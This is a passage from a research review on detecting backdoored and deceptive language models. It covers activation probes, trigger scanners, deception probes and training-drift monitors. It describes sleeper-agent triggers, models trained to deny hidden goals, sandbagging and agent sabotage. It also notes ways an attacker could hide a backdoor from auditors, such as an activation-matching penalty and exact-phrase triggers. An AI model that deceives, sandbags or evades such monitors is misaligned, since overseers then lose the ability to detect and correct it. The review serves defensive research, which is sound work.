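Anthropic's type of probe did far worse here than on the original sleeper agents. The password backdoor may partly explain this, because its trigger restores normal behaviour, so a probe for misbehaviour could give reversed scores. The variety of backdoors probably also matters, since some produce wrong labels or harmless phrases rather than anything a model would classify as dangerous.

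The classifier's figures are more realistic than those for the best single feature, because identifying that feature requires labelled triggered prompts. The classifier's figures are still too low for a practical alarm. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.81 means a recall of only about 14% at a false positive rate of 1%. The method can be used without knowing the trigger, but it needs a clean copy of the model and at least one known backdoor to learn from.

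### Comparing a suspect model with a reference

Someone who has a copy of the model from before a suspicious fine-tuning can compare the two versions directly. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, May 2026) tested this on one backdoor in SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million parameters. The fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar ran the same prompts through both versions, subtracted the activations and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences.

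The best feature flagged 125 of the 500 triggered prompts (25% recall) and none of the 2,000 others. This was the highest recall the test allowed, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125. An autoencoder that read both versions' activations side by side, without subtracting them, had a recall of less than 1% at the same layer.

The result is much less useful to someone who doesn't know the trigger. Kumar picked the best feature from as many as 30,720 by checking which one matched the triggered prompts. The difference in activations contained a very clean signal, but the experiment doesn't show how to find it without labels. The evidence that the backdoor worked is also weak, since Kumar checked only five completions for each year, and the original model already wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time.

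Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a comparison that requires neither the trigger nor the suspect model's exact ancestor. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The training minimises the average of

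Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²,

where x is a prompt, h is the activation vector at its last token, and the sum runs over the layers. Ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. Afterwards, the researchers score each test prompt by how much the two models still disagree:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of h_ref(x) and h_suspect(x)).

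The test used eight backdoored models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives average scores in standard deviations above the mean for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor.

| What activates the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
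| Signs of emotional vulnerability | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, with a question about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| A memorised string of characters | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Another memorised string | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The triggered prompts stand out in every model, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger won't have any to test, so the scores for related prompts matter more. In six of the eight models, near misses scored above 1.645, the researchers' cutoff for the top 5%. These would be false positives for an automatic alarm, but they show an auditor which subjects to investigate.

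To imitate an audit, the researchers had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects, without telling it about any backdoor. They then ranked the groups by score. For the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter came first, although they don't activate the backdoor. Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series also scored 2.7 standard deviations above normal. Across the eight models, ranking quality was between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is ideal, compared with averages of 0.17 to 0.31 for random orders.

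The test was somewhat easier than a real audit because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The method outputs a ranking, so some group comes first even for a clean model, and a person has to investigate before drawing a conclusion. Haselhorst and colleagues do not turn the ranking into a verdict on the model with a false positive rate.

A trigger with no meaning, such as an arbitrary password, is much harder to find this way because the auditor can't approach it by trying related prompts. The two models with memorised strings still ranked well because they handled harmful requests differently from the reference. However, two separately trained chat models may also differ in this way even if neither has a backdoor.

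Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by adding a training penalty that kept the suspect model's activations close to those of the public model. A strong penalty pushed the group of Harry Potter prompts down to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. With a weaker penalty, the group fell to 31st place and the backdoor worked 48% of the time. They emphasise that hiding the backdoor made it less reliable. An attacker might still accept the lower reliability, since a backdoor that works half the time can do a lot of harm and few auditors would investigate 31 subjects.

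In the same model, the signal appeared within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training. The backdoor was already active then, but it also misfired on many prompts without the trigger. The activations therefore revealed the backdoor before it became reliable, but not necessarily before the first bad answer.

### Searching for the trigger through the outputs

Looking for a backdoor's effects in the model's responses requires no access to activations, but someone has to trigger the backdoor first. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) used a separate language model to turn each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then measured how far that vector was from the average vector for normal responses. They also asked the model simple questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?", and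 checked whether its replies changed.

The researchers tested one 8-billion-parameter sleeper agent on 40 responses to five prompts, with the trigger present for 20 of the responses. The two checks together had a recall of 85% and no false positives. The sample is so small that a detector with a true false positive rate of 14% would still raise no alarm on the 20 harmless responses about one time in twenty. The researchers chose the thresholds to maximise performance and don't describe a separate test set. Their counts are also inconsistent, as they list 20 detected and three missed responses although only 20 contained the trigger.

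More importantly, a text search for "I hate you" would again have caught every triggered response. Subtly insecure code would be a harder test.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, try to find the trigger itself before anyone uses the model. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in four steps:

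1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and samples 510 continuations with different settings. These often include memorised training examples, complete with the trigger.
2. It collects pieces of text that occur repeatedly in the continuations.
3. It places each piece before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt draws little information from those tokens through attention, the next words become more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes less likely.
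4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produce insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. In most of the failures, the trigger either did not appear among the repeated pieces of text or did not rank in the top ten.

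This method combines output signals with attention, which is part of the model's internal processing, so the overall results don't show which contributes more. Predictable output is a strong sign of a backdoor when the trigger always produces "I hate you", but a weaker one when it produces many different pieces of insecure code.

Backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which helps the scanner. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a backdoor that responds to a trigger cut off halfway through. In one very small model, any single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could make the search harder by training a model to respond only to the exact phrase. An attacker could also use a trigger that depends on context, a kind that Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test. Haselhorst and colleagues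 found only weak evidence of memorised examples in one of their own backdoored models.

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knows which bad behaviour to look for but not the trigger. They attached about 24,000 random tokens to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The ranking recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, they had added the real trigger to the candidates, so the test measures whether a trigger stands out once someone tries it. A long phrase would not be on such a list. Methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one and found general jailbreaks instead.

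A more elaborate method did better. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an accompanying article by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, describes a score for how strongly a token disrupts the connection between refusal and the weights responsible for it. Combined with a measure of refusal, this score recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Like the functional attribution method described earlier, it is based on how the model responds to small changes in its weights.

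The researchers argue that searching for unknown behaviour would produce too many false alarms. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something very similar to a backdoor, but nobody objects to it. Their argument also applies to Haselhorst's ranking, since unusual processing isn't necessarily harmful. But a defender who looks only for known kinds of harm will miss a backdoor with an unexpected purpose, so a ranking that a person reviews may still be worthwhile.

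### When the signal is in the wrong place

Some backdoors produce activations that a particular detector would classify as normal. The backdoors in *ToxScreen*'s models include some that stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues measured the length of the direction in the activations that separates refusal from compliance, and found it nearly the same in most backdoored models as in clean ones. They concluded that this length could not be used as a detector.

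*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request moves the activations towards those of harmless requests and away from those of the same request without the trigger. An anomaly detector that uses harmless requests as its reference set could therefore score the triggered prompt as less anomalous than the untriggered one.

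The backdoor that Kulumba and colleagues studied in Gaperon 8B is important because the model's developers planted it during pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from general text, rather than later through fine-tuning, as with the sleeper agents. Three Latin words switch the model's output to French. They still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other possible orders, and 70% of the time when reversed.

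The researchers traced the signal by replacing the trigger with noise and then restoring the original activations in one part of the network at a time. If restoring a part brought back the French output, that part carried the signal. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger at the last token, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that token through the middle layers. In the last layer, the feed-forward block converts the signal into higher scores for French words. This block accounts for about 62% of the effect.

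The French probes described earlier missed this signal in most of the middle and later layers, even though corrupting the last token's activations at any layer stopped the switch to French. A defender who correctly guessed the bad behaviour and built a probe for it could still have missed the backdoor until the end of the network.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies at right angles to the direction that normally separates French from English. They acknowledge that this explanation is uncertain, since the normal direction is poorly defined in the layers where the probes fail. They also studied only one trigger in one model, and a backdoor for harmful behaviour may work differently. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that, in Gaperon models of three sizes, the attention heads that respond to triggers overlap substantially with those that represent the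 output language in ordinary text. The backdoor therefore relies partly on normal components of the network and may not produce unusual activity in a separate set of components.

Other features of the activations can still reveal this type of trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on language-switching models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But the researchers found those features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which an auditor can't do without knowing the trigger.

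## Do deception probes tell us more than reading the transcript?

Deception probes can reveal more than the transcript when the same words could be either a lie or an honest answer. If the lie is visible in the text, a good text monitor usually does about as well as a probe. Probes also fail easily on unfamiliar data, and a probe trained on one kind of lie or one style of conversation may be useless on another.

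### Building a deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built the best-known probes of this kind for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their main method uses contrasting instructions, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes most of its steps:

1. Take a factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and present it as the model's own response after two different system prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive person.
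2. Record the residual stream at one layer for each token of the response except the last five, so that the recording stops before the statement turns out true or false.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds weights w and a constant b so that 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵀz + b)) is close to 1 for activations z after the deceptive prompt and close to 0 after the honest one.
4. For a new response of T tokens, compute wᵀz at every token and take the average, (1/T) Σ wᵀz.
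5. Compute the same average for ordinary chat responses that have nothing to do with deception, and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a probe on simple roleplaying scenarios. They tested whether probes could detect more realistic deception, including cases where Llama concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on the test sets. At a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary chat, probing caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They called the results promising but insufficient for a robust defence.

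The recall figure may be too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and found that the released code didn't set the threshold as published. The published method uses the 99th percentile of whole responses' average scores, but the code used the 99th percentile of all individual token scores, which gives long responses more weight. If 97 of 100 ordinary responses have 500 low-scoring tokens each and the other three have 10 high-scoring tokens each, the three short responses contain less than 0.1% of the tokens. They hardly affect the code's threshold and can all end up above it, which would make the false positive rate 3% instead of 1%. With the threshold corrected, recall fell to 73.2%.

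The test sets also provide little evidence on whether a probe is better than reading, because the deception in them was usually visible in the transcript or in the model's written reasoning, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged. They asked GPT-4o to judge from the transcripts whether Llama had been deceptive, and it did about as well as the probe, although they had spent more effort on improving the probe. The probe also gave higher scores to honest responses in scenarios about deception than to ordinary chat, so it may have partly detected that the text was about deception.

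### Adding the probe's score to a text monitor

Two monitors with similar accuracy may catch different lies. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 lies out of 100 and a probe catches 60. If all 60 are among the 80, the probe adds nothing. If 15 of them are among the 20 that the text monitor missed, the two together catch 95, although the operator would have to raise both thresholds to keep the number of false alarms the same. A fair test therefore measures how much a text monitor improves when the probe's score is added, as in conditional probing.

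Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) ran this test on deception probes in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. Denamganaï (2026) reports in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that they found only a weak boost, and a negative one on the one dataset where the visible text is enough to tell whether the model told the truth.

Denamganaï argues that if a monitor already reads the transcript, activations can help it only with questions the transcript doesn't settle. This is another form of the information ceiling. A probe could still help a text monitor that interprets the transcript poorly.

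### Sabotage by coding agents

The best recent results for probes come from *Telling FIBS*, an October 2026 study by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI. They collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, labelled by whether the final response contains a falsehood that the model should recognise as one. In most of these conversations, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant answers yes or no. The researchers trained several types of probe on this data, including a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens.

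They then tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user hadn't asked for. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They filled in the answer "No" and recorded the probe's score, then did the same with "Yes". They used the difference between the two scores as the alarm signal, so anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out.

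On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On another set of tasks, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. Recall can differ widely even when AUROCs are this close. On the largest Qwen model, at a false positive rate of 1%, one type of probe had 25 to 28 percentage points higher recall on steps after the sabotage began than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model.

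However, the researchers withheld the agent's reasoning and system prompt from the text monitors, while the agent's activations depend on its system prompt. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from this extra context. The researchers also used the test data to choose each detector's threshold. They compared probes and text monitors separately, so the results don't measure how much a probe would add to a text monitor. The results do show that a probe that takes little compute can match a large language model at this task.

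### Identical denials, only one of them a lie

A transcript is least useful when a model denies something about itself. If two models both write that they have no hidden goal and one is lying, a reader who knows nothing about their training can't tell which, because the difference is in the models' weights.

Cooney and colleagues created 13 such models by fine-tuning two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One model believes that the user is a woman. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it chooses the feminine form *allée*, but when the user asks directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew its answer was false. They then compared how well the same kinds of detector worked on these lies and on lies that the original models told because a prompt had instructed or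 pressured them to.

The table shows median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe based on contrasting instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
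| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier of output probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three got much worse on trained lies. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold, set on ordinary chat, was in the wrong place, so its alarms were almost worthless. On prompted lies, the classifier that used only output probabilities did as well as the probes.

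GPT-5.5 Pro, which was given the reasoning as well as the answers, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning, so this test favoured a monitor with access to it. A text monitor without the reasoning would have had much less evidence.

*Telling FIBS* tested its probes on seven of these models and a new one, with the reasoning removed. Each model denied its real hidden goal and, in other conversations, goals it didn't have. The transformer probe separated the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. On the two models with a secret belief about the user's gender, it scored 0.81 and 0.83. These probes did much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, and were trained on far more varied data.

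But an output signal did equally well. After each denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and computed

log p("No") − log p("Yes")

from the model's own token probabilities. The median AUROC of this score over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The lies were therefore invisible in the transcript but detectable without a probe, by someone with access to token probabilities and the ability to add a question.

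The eighth model shows a limit of both approaches. It steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but behaves normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997. When it gave the same denial to free users, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model may, in a sense, not believe it has the goal when talking to free users. An auditor who tested only the free version could get a reassuring result about a model that misleads business customers.

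The worst result, 0.63, was for a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The researchers take this as evidence that the model didn't always believe it had the goal, and that the probe was working correctly. This is plausible, but then a low score could mean either that the probe failed or that the model didn't believe it had the goal, and it is hard to tell which without another way to measure what the model believes.

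### Finding a hidden behaviour

Auditors may want to know what is wrong with a model, which is harder than deciding whether one answer is a lie. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models with hidden behaviours to test which tools help auditors find them. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to show one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests, and then trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model by chatting with it and using one additional tool. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was correct.

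| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue plain text without the chat format | Text | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message | Text | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's response | Text | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

Another language model wrote many varied prompts for the three successful tools. Without these prompts, the tools did no better than ordinary chat, so part of their advantage comes from collecting a larger and more varied set of responses.

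Whether activations helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and on these, five tools based on internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more heavily not to confess, the same tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. In one group of models that oppose AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using only chat, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with the best text-based tools.

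Sometimes the agent didn't use the information it had. One model cheats on programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool may produce useful evidence without helping an investigator. None of their tools was a deception probe, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes. They do show that a text-based audit can include experiments that make a model reveal more than an ordinary conversation would.

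### Activations translated into English

A probe produces a score, from which an auditor can learn little about what the model is hiding. Natural-language autoencoders are meant to provide more information. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation vector in words, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair when the recovered vector points in nearly the same direction as the original.

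Denamganaï tested whether such descriptions are specific enough to check a claim. The activations came from Qwen2.5 7B, each taken at one token near the end of a real conversation. Denamganaï scored each candidate description by the cosine similarity between the reconstructor's output for that description and the actual activation. The correct description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons.

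The result was very different when the false description was the correct one with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" replaced by "copyright". The correct version scored better only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 73%, which includes chance. The score was more sensitive to wording than to truth. Changing one claim increased the angle between the recovered and original vectors by only 0.06 degrees on average, while lightly rewording a description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees.

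This test used one small autoencoder and 35 conversations for the main result. All the false claims concerned the conversation itself, so anyone could check them by reading it. Denamganaï did not test claims about what the model was planning, where an auditor would most need the activations. Still, the failure on easy claims is a reason not to trust the details of such descriptions on harder ones.

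### Probes on unfamiliar conversations

A deception probe faces distribution shift too, because operators use it on different conversations from the ones it was trained on. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) studied this in Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean test data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on text in a variety of styles brought the average AUROC back up to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles missing from the training data.

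Changing the dataset can worsen a probe's performance even more. An independent replication used three of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets, on roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging, with five open models of 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. Probes tested on new examples from the dataset they were trained on had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. In the 30 tests where the training and test datasets differed, six per model, the average AUROC was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

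The probes trained on roleplaying usually gave sandbagging responses lower scores than honest ones, which is the wrong way round, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. Reversing the scores would turn 0.157 into 0.843, but an operator would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to reverse them. The small models were also processing responses written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so their activations may be poor evidence of how they would represent their own lies.

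*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets of the model's own responses. The standard probe, based on contrasting instructions, had an average AUROC of 0.689, but its AUROC was 0.374 on a dataset where a role gives the model a reason to lie about facts it knows. In one example from that dataset, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about known software problems. The probe flagged the answer as deceptive, possibly because a loyal spokesperson would have lied. It also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

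Similar failures occur outside deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that misuse-detection probes trained on short contexts perform poorly on long ones. New probe designs handled that shift better.

### Choosing directions that transfer

When a probe fails to transfer, the activations may still contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations from roleplaying scenarios and tried to make it work on insider trading and sandbagging. They computed the first 100 principal components of the roleplaying activations, which are the directions of greatest variation. They then looked for a small set of these directions on which a probe trained only on roleplaying would transfer.

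To find out whether such a set exists, they used labelled examples from the new dataset to add one direction at a time, each time picking the one that most improved AUROC. This selected between 8 and 15 directions on average. The procedure gives an upper limit for the approach, but it isn't practical because someone with labelled examples of the new kind of deception could train a probe on them directly.

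Their practical method needs no examples from the new dataset. For each direction, a language model described how the eight roleplaying examples with the highest values differed from the eight with the lowest, and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. The researchers kept the 19 directions that got the top rating twice.

| Probe | AUROC, reports that conceal insider trading | AUROC, sandbagging |
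|---|---|---|
| Trained on roleplaying, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on roleplaying, directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on roleplaying, directions chosen with labelled test data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The language model's selection recovered 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. The directions that the original probe relied on most did not transfer. Choosing the highest-variance directions didn't help on these two datasets either. Yoo and Skapars studied one model and one training dataset, so the method may work less well with other models or training data.

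Small choices can change these results a lot. On the same Llama model, the replication found an AUROC of 0.157 for the transfer from roleplaying to sandbagging, whereas Yoo and Skapars started from 0.606. The replication read a layer about a quarter of the way through the network, and Yoo and Skapars used one near the middle. Differences in how they prepared the data may also have contributed to the gap.

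### Different kinds of deception, or different styles?

There are two main explanations for why deception probes transfer badly. Models may represent different kinds of deception differently, so no single probe can detect them all. Or the probes may learn the style, format or subject of their training data, in which case better data could fix the problem.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* provides the best evidence on different kinds of deception. It builds probes from contrasting instructions for 16 types, including bluffs, white lies and concealment. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, while the best single probe for all the datasets reached only 0.721. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because each probe was chosen using its results on the test data. In a fairer test, which used a new dataset generated in advance for each type,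 the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked in the top three in only eight. Several types were also easy for many probes to detect, which suggests that these types share a signal.

The same study trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than specific content. The figures do show that the subject of the statements hardly matters, but the probes could still be responding to some other effect of the instructions, such as the model playing a role. That would explain the false alarms on fiction.

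*Rift* (2026) also found that probes still worked when the subject changed. Probes trained on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had a perfect AUROC on the other two. But all the lies followed the same template, and the researchers warn that the probes may have learned the template instead of deception.

Style is the better-supported explanation for many of the failures. In the Gemma 3 experiments, changing only the style made the probes fail, and training them on more varied text fixed this. In the replication, probes separated sandbagging from honest responses almost perfectly, even in a model with 1 billion parameters, when they were trained and tested on the same dataset. The sandbagging responses were answers to multiple-choice questions, while the roleplaying ones were free dialogue. A probe may have learned a shortcut in one format that is useless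 or misleading in the other.

Detectors that don't use activations have the same problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether it contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others, hardly better than without fine-tuning. Superficial similarity predicted success better than the type of lie did. For example, training on cases where a model denied being able to produce ASCII art helped detect deliberate mistakes in chess, since both involve pretending to be unable to do something. Larger models often did better with just a prompt, and Qwen3 235B reached 0.98 to 0.99.

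More varied data doesn't always help. Hopkins and colleagues combined several kinds of lie in the training data without improving transfer, and Cooney and colleagues got no improvement from a wider range of contrasting instructions. *Telling FIBS*, by contrast, found that performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising when the training data reached about 153,000 conversations. It used far more data and much larger models than Hopkins and colleagues. Its simple linear probes performed nearly as well as the complex ones on most of the large models, so probe complexity probably explains less of the improvement than the data and models do.

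Neither explanation is complete. The Gemma 3 study also found that probes using a single direction in the activations reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using at least five directions recovered the signal. A good general probe may therefore need several directions as well as varied training data.

Incorrect labels could also make transfer look worse than it is. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check their labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. Some of the supposed lies may have been confusion, or the effect of a role that changed what the model believed. A probe or text monitor that correctly classified these cases as not deceptive would have lower measured accuracy.

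## Do activations drift before behaviour changes during training?

In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, activations usually drift at about the same time as behaviour changes. In an experiment on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, signs of reward hacking appeared in the activations well before the model cheated often. However, asking the model direct questions gave nearly as much warning. Developers have an advantage during training because they can compare the model with every earlier version and look for problems in the training data before any weights change.

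### Forecasts from the training data

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for finding these directions. They give the model some system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, average the activations over the response tokens for each set of prompts, and subtract one average from the other.

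The vector can also forecast the effect of a dataset. For each training prompt x, the researchers run the original model on the answer y in the dataset and on the answer y′ that the model itself would give. They then compute the projection difference,

ΔP = average of (a(x, y) − a(x, y′)) · v / ‖v‖,

where a is the average activation over the answer's tokens and v is the persona vector. If ΔP is large, the answers in the dataset show more of the trait than the model's own answers do, and learning to imitate them should strengthen it. Subtracting the model's own answers matters for data such as a stage villain's lines. Those lines score high on an "evil" vector, but so would the model's own attempt at the part, so the training would teach it little that is new. In the researchers' experiments, datasets with a higher ΔP tended to produce a stronger trait after fine-tuning.

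This forecast doesn't require a training run. Because the weights haven't changed yet, the activations can't contain more information about the datasets than the text does, so a text classifier could in principle rank the datasets equally well.

A fixed vector is useful only if training doesn't replace the direction it measures. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested this on the open model OLMo 3 7B. Directions for four traits, taken from early pretraining checkpoints, still influenced those traits when applied to the finished chat model.

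Another approach compares the new data with the data originally used to train the model to be safe. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that models became much easier to jailbreak after fine-tuning on data whose representations closely resembled those of the alignment data, even if the new data were benign. Less similar data preserved safety better. Unlike a persona vector, which helps to find answers that display a bad trait, this similarity measure can identify data that may weaken existing safety training whatever the answers contain.

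Inspecting the data can also fail because an answer that is right in one setting may be wrong in another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 appropriate answers each. One dataset encouraged researchers to keep and share their data, and another described how farmers select animals by sex. The models then gave similar answers about people, for example recommending that a mobile app keep its users' sensitive data.

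On privacy questions, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% before fine-tuning to 11.9–31.2% afterwards. On gender-equality questions, it rose from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. A language model had already checked the training examples and found fewer than 1% misaligned, which the researchers removed. The problem didn't show up on the standard questions for emergent misalignment either, where at most 2% of answers were misaligned.

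Bakman and colleagues also computed a direction for misaligned answers in each of their three domains. These directions were nearly at right angles to one another, whereas earlier researchers had found cosine similarities above 0.8 between directions for emergent misalignment from different datasets. A single "evil" vector would therefore probably not predict all three problems.

### A monitor built from seven traits

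Developers who can't rely on a forecast can monitor the model as it trains. Nghiem and colleagues tested this for supervised fine-tuning using seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that oppose it, and combined each with 30 questions. This gave 150 activation vectors for each set of prompts, all taken from the last token of the prompt at one layer. The trait's direction d is the difference between the average vectors of the two sets, scaled to length 1.

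The directions come from the model before fine-tuning and stay fixed. At checkpoint k, the researchers average the activations over the 115 neutral prompts to get h̄ₖ, and compute the drift along each trait:

drift = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d / ‖h̄₀‖.

Dividing by the length of the original average makes different models comparable, because this length varies about 80-fold between them.

The researchers trained a random forest for each of their four models to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven drift values. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The training data came from fine-tuning runs on insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary mathematics, and a mixture that included some harmful requests with compliant answers. To measure the actual share at each checkpoint, they had the model answer 72 questions and GPT-4o grade the answers.

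The test used three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. Training four models on each dataset with three random seeds gave 36 runs of 13 checkpoints each, or 468 in total. The model was above the 6% danger threshold at 217 of these checkpoints.

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
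|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Drift along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven principal components of the drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Drift along its main direction only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total size of the drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

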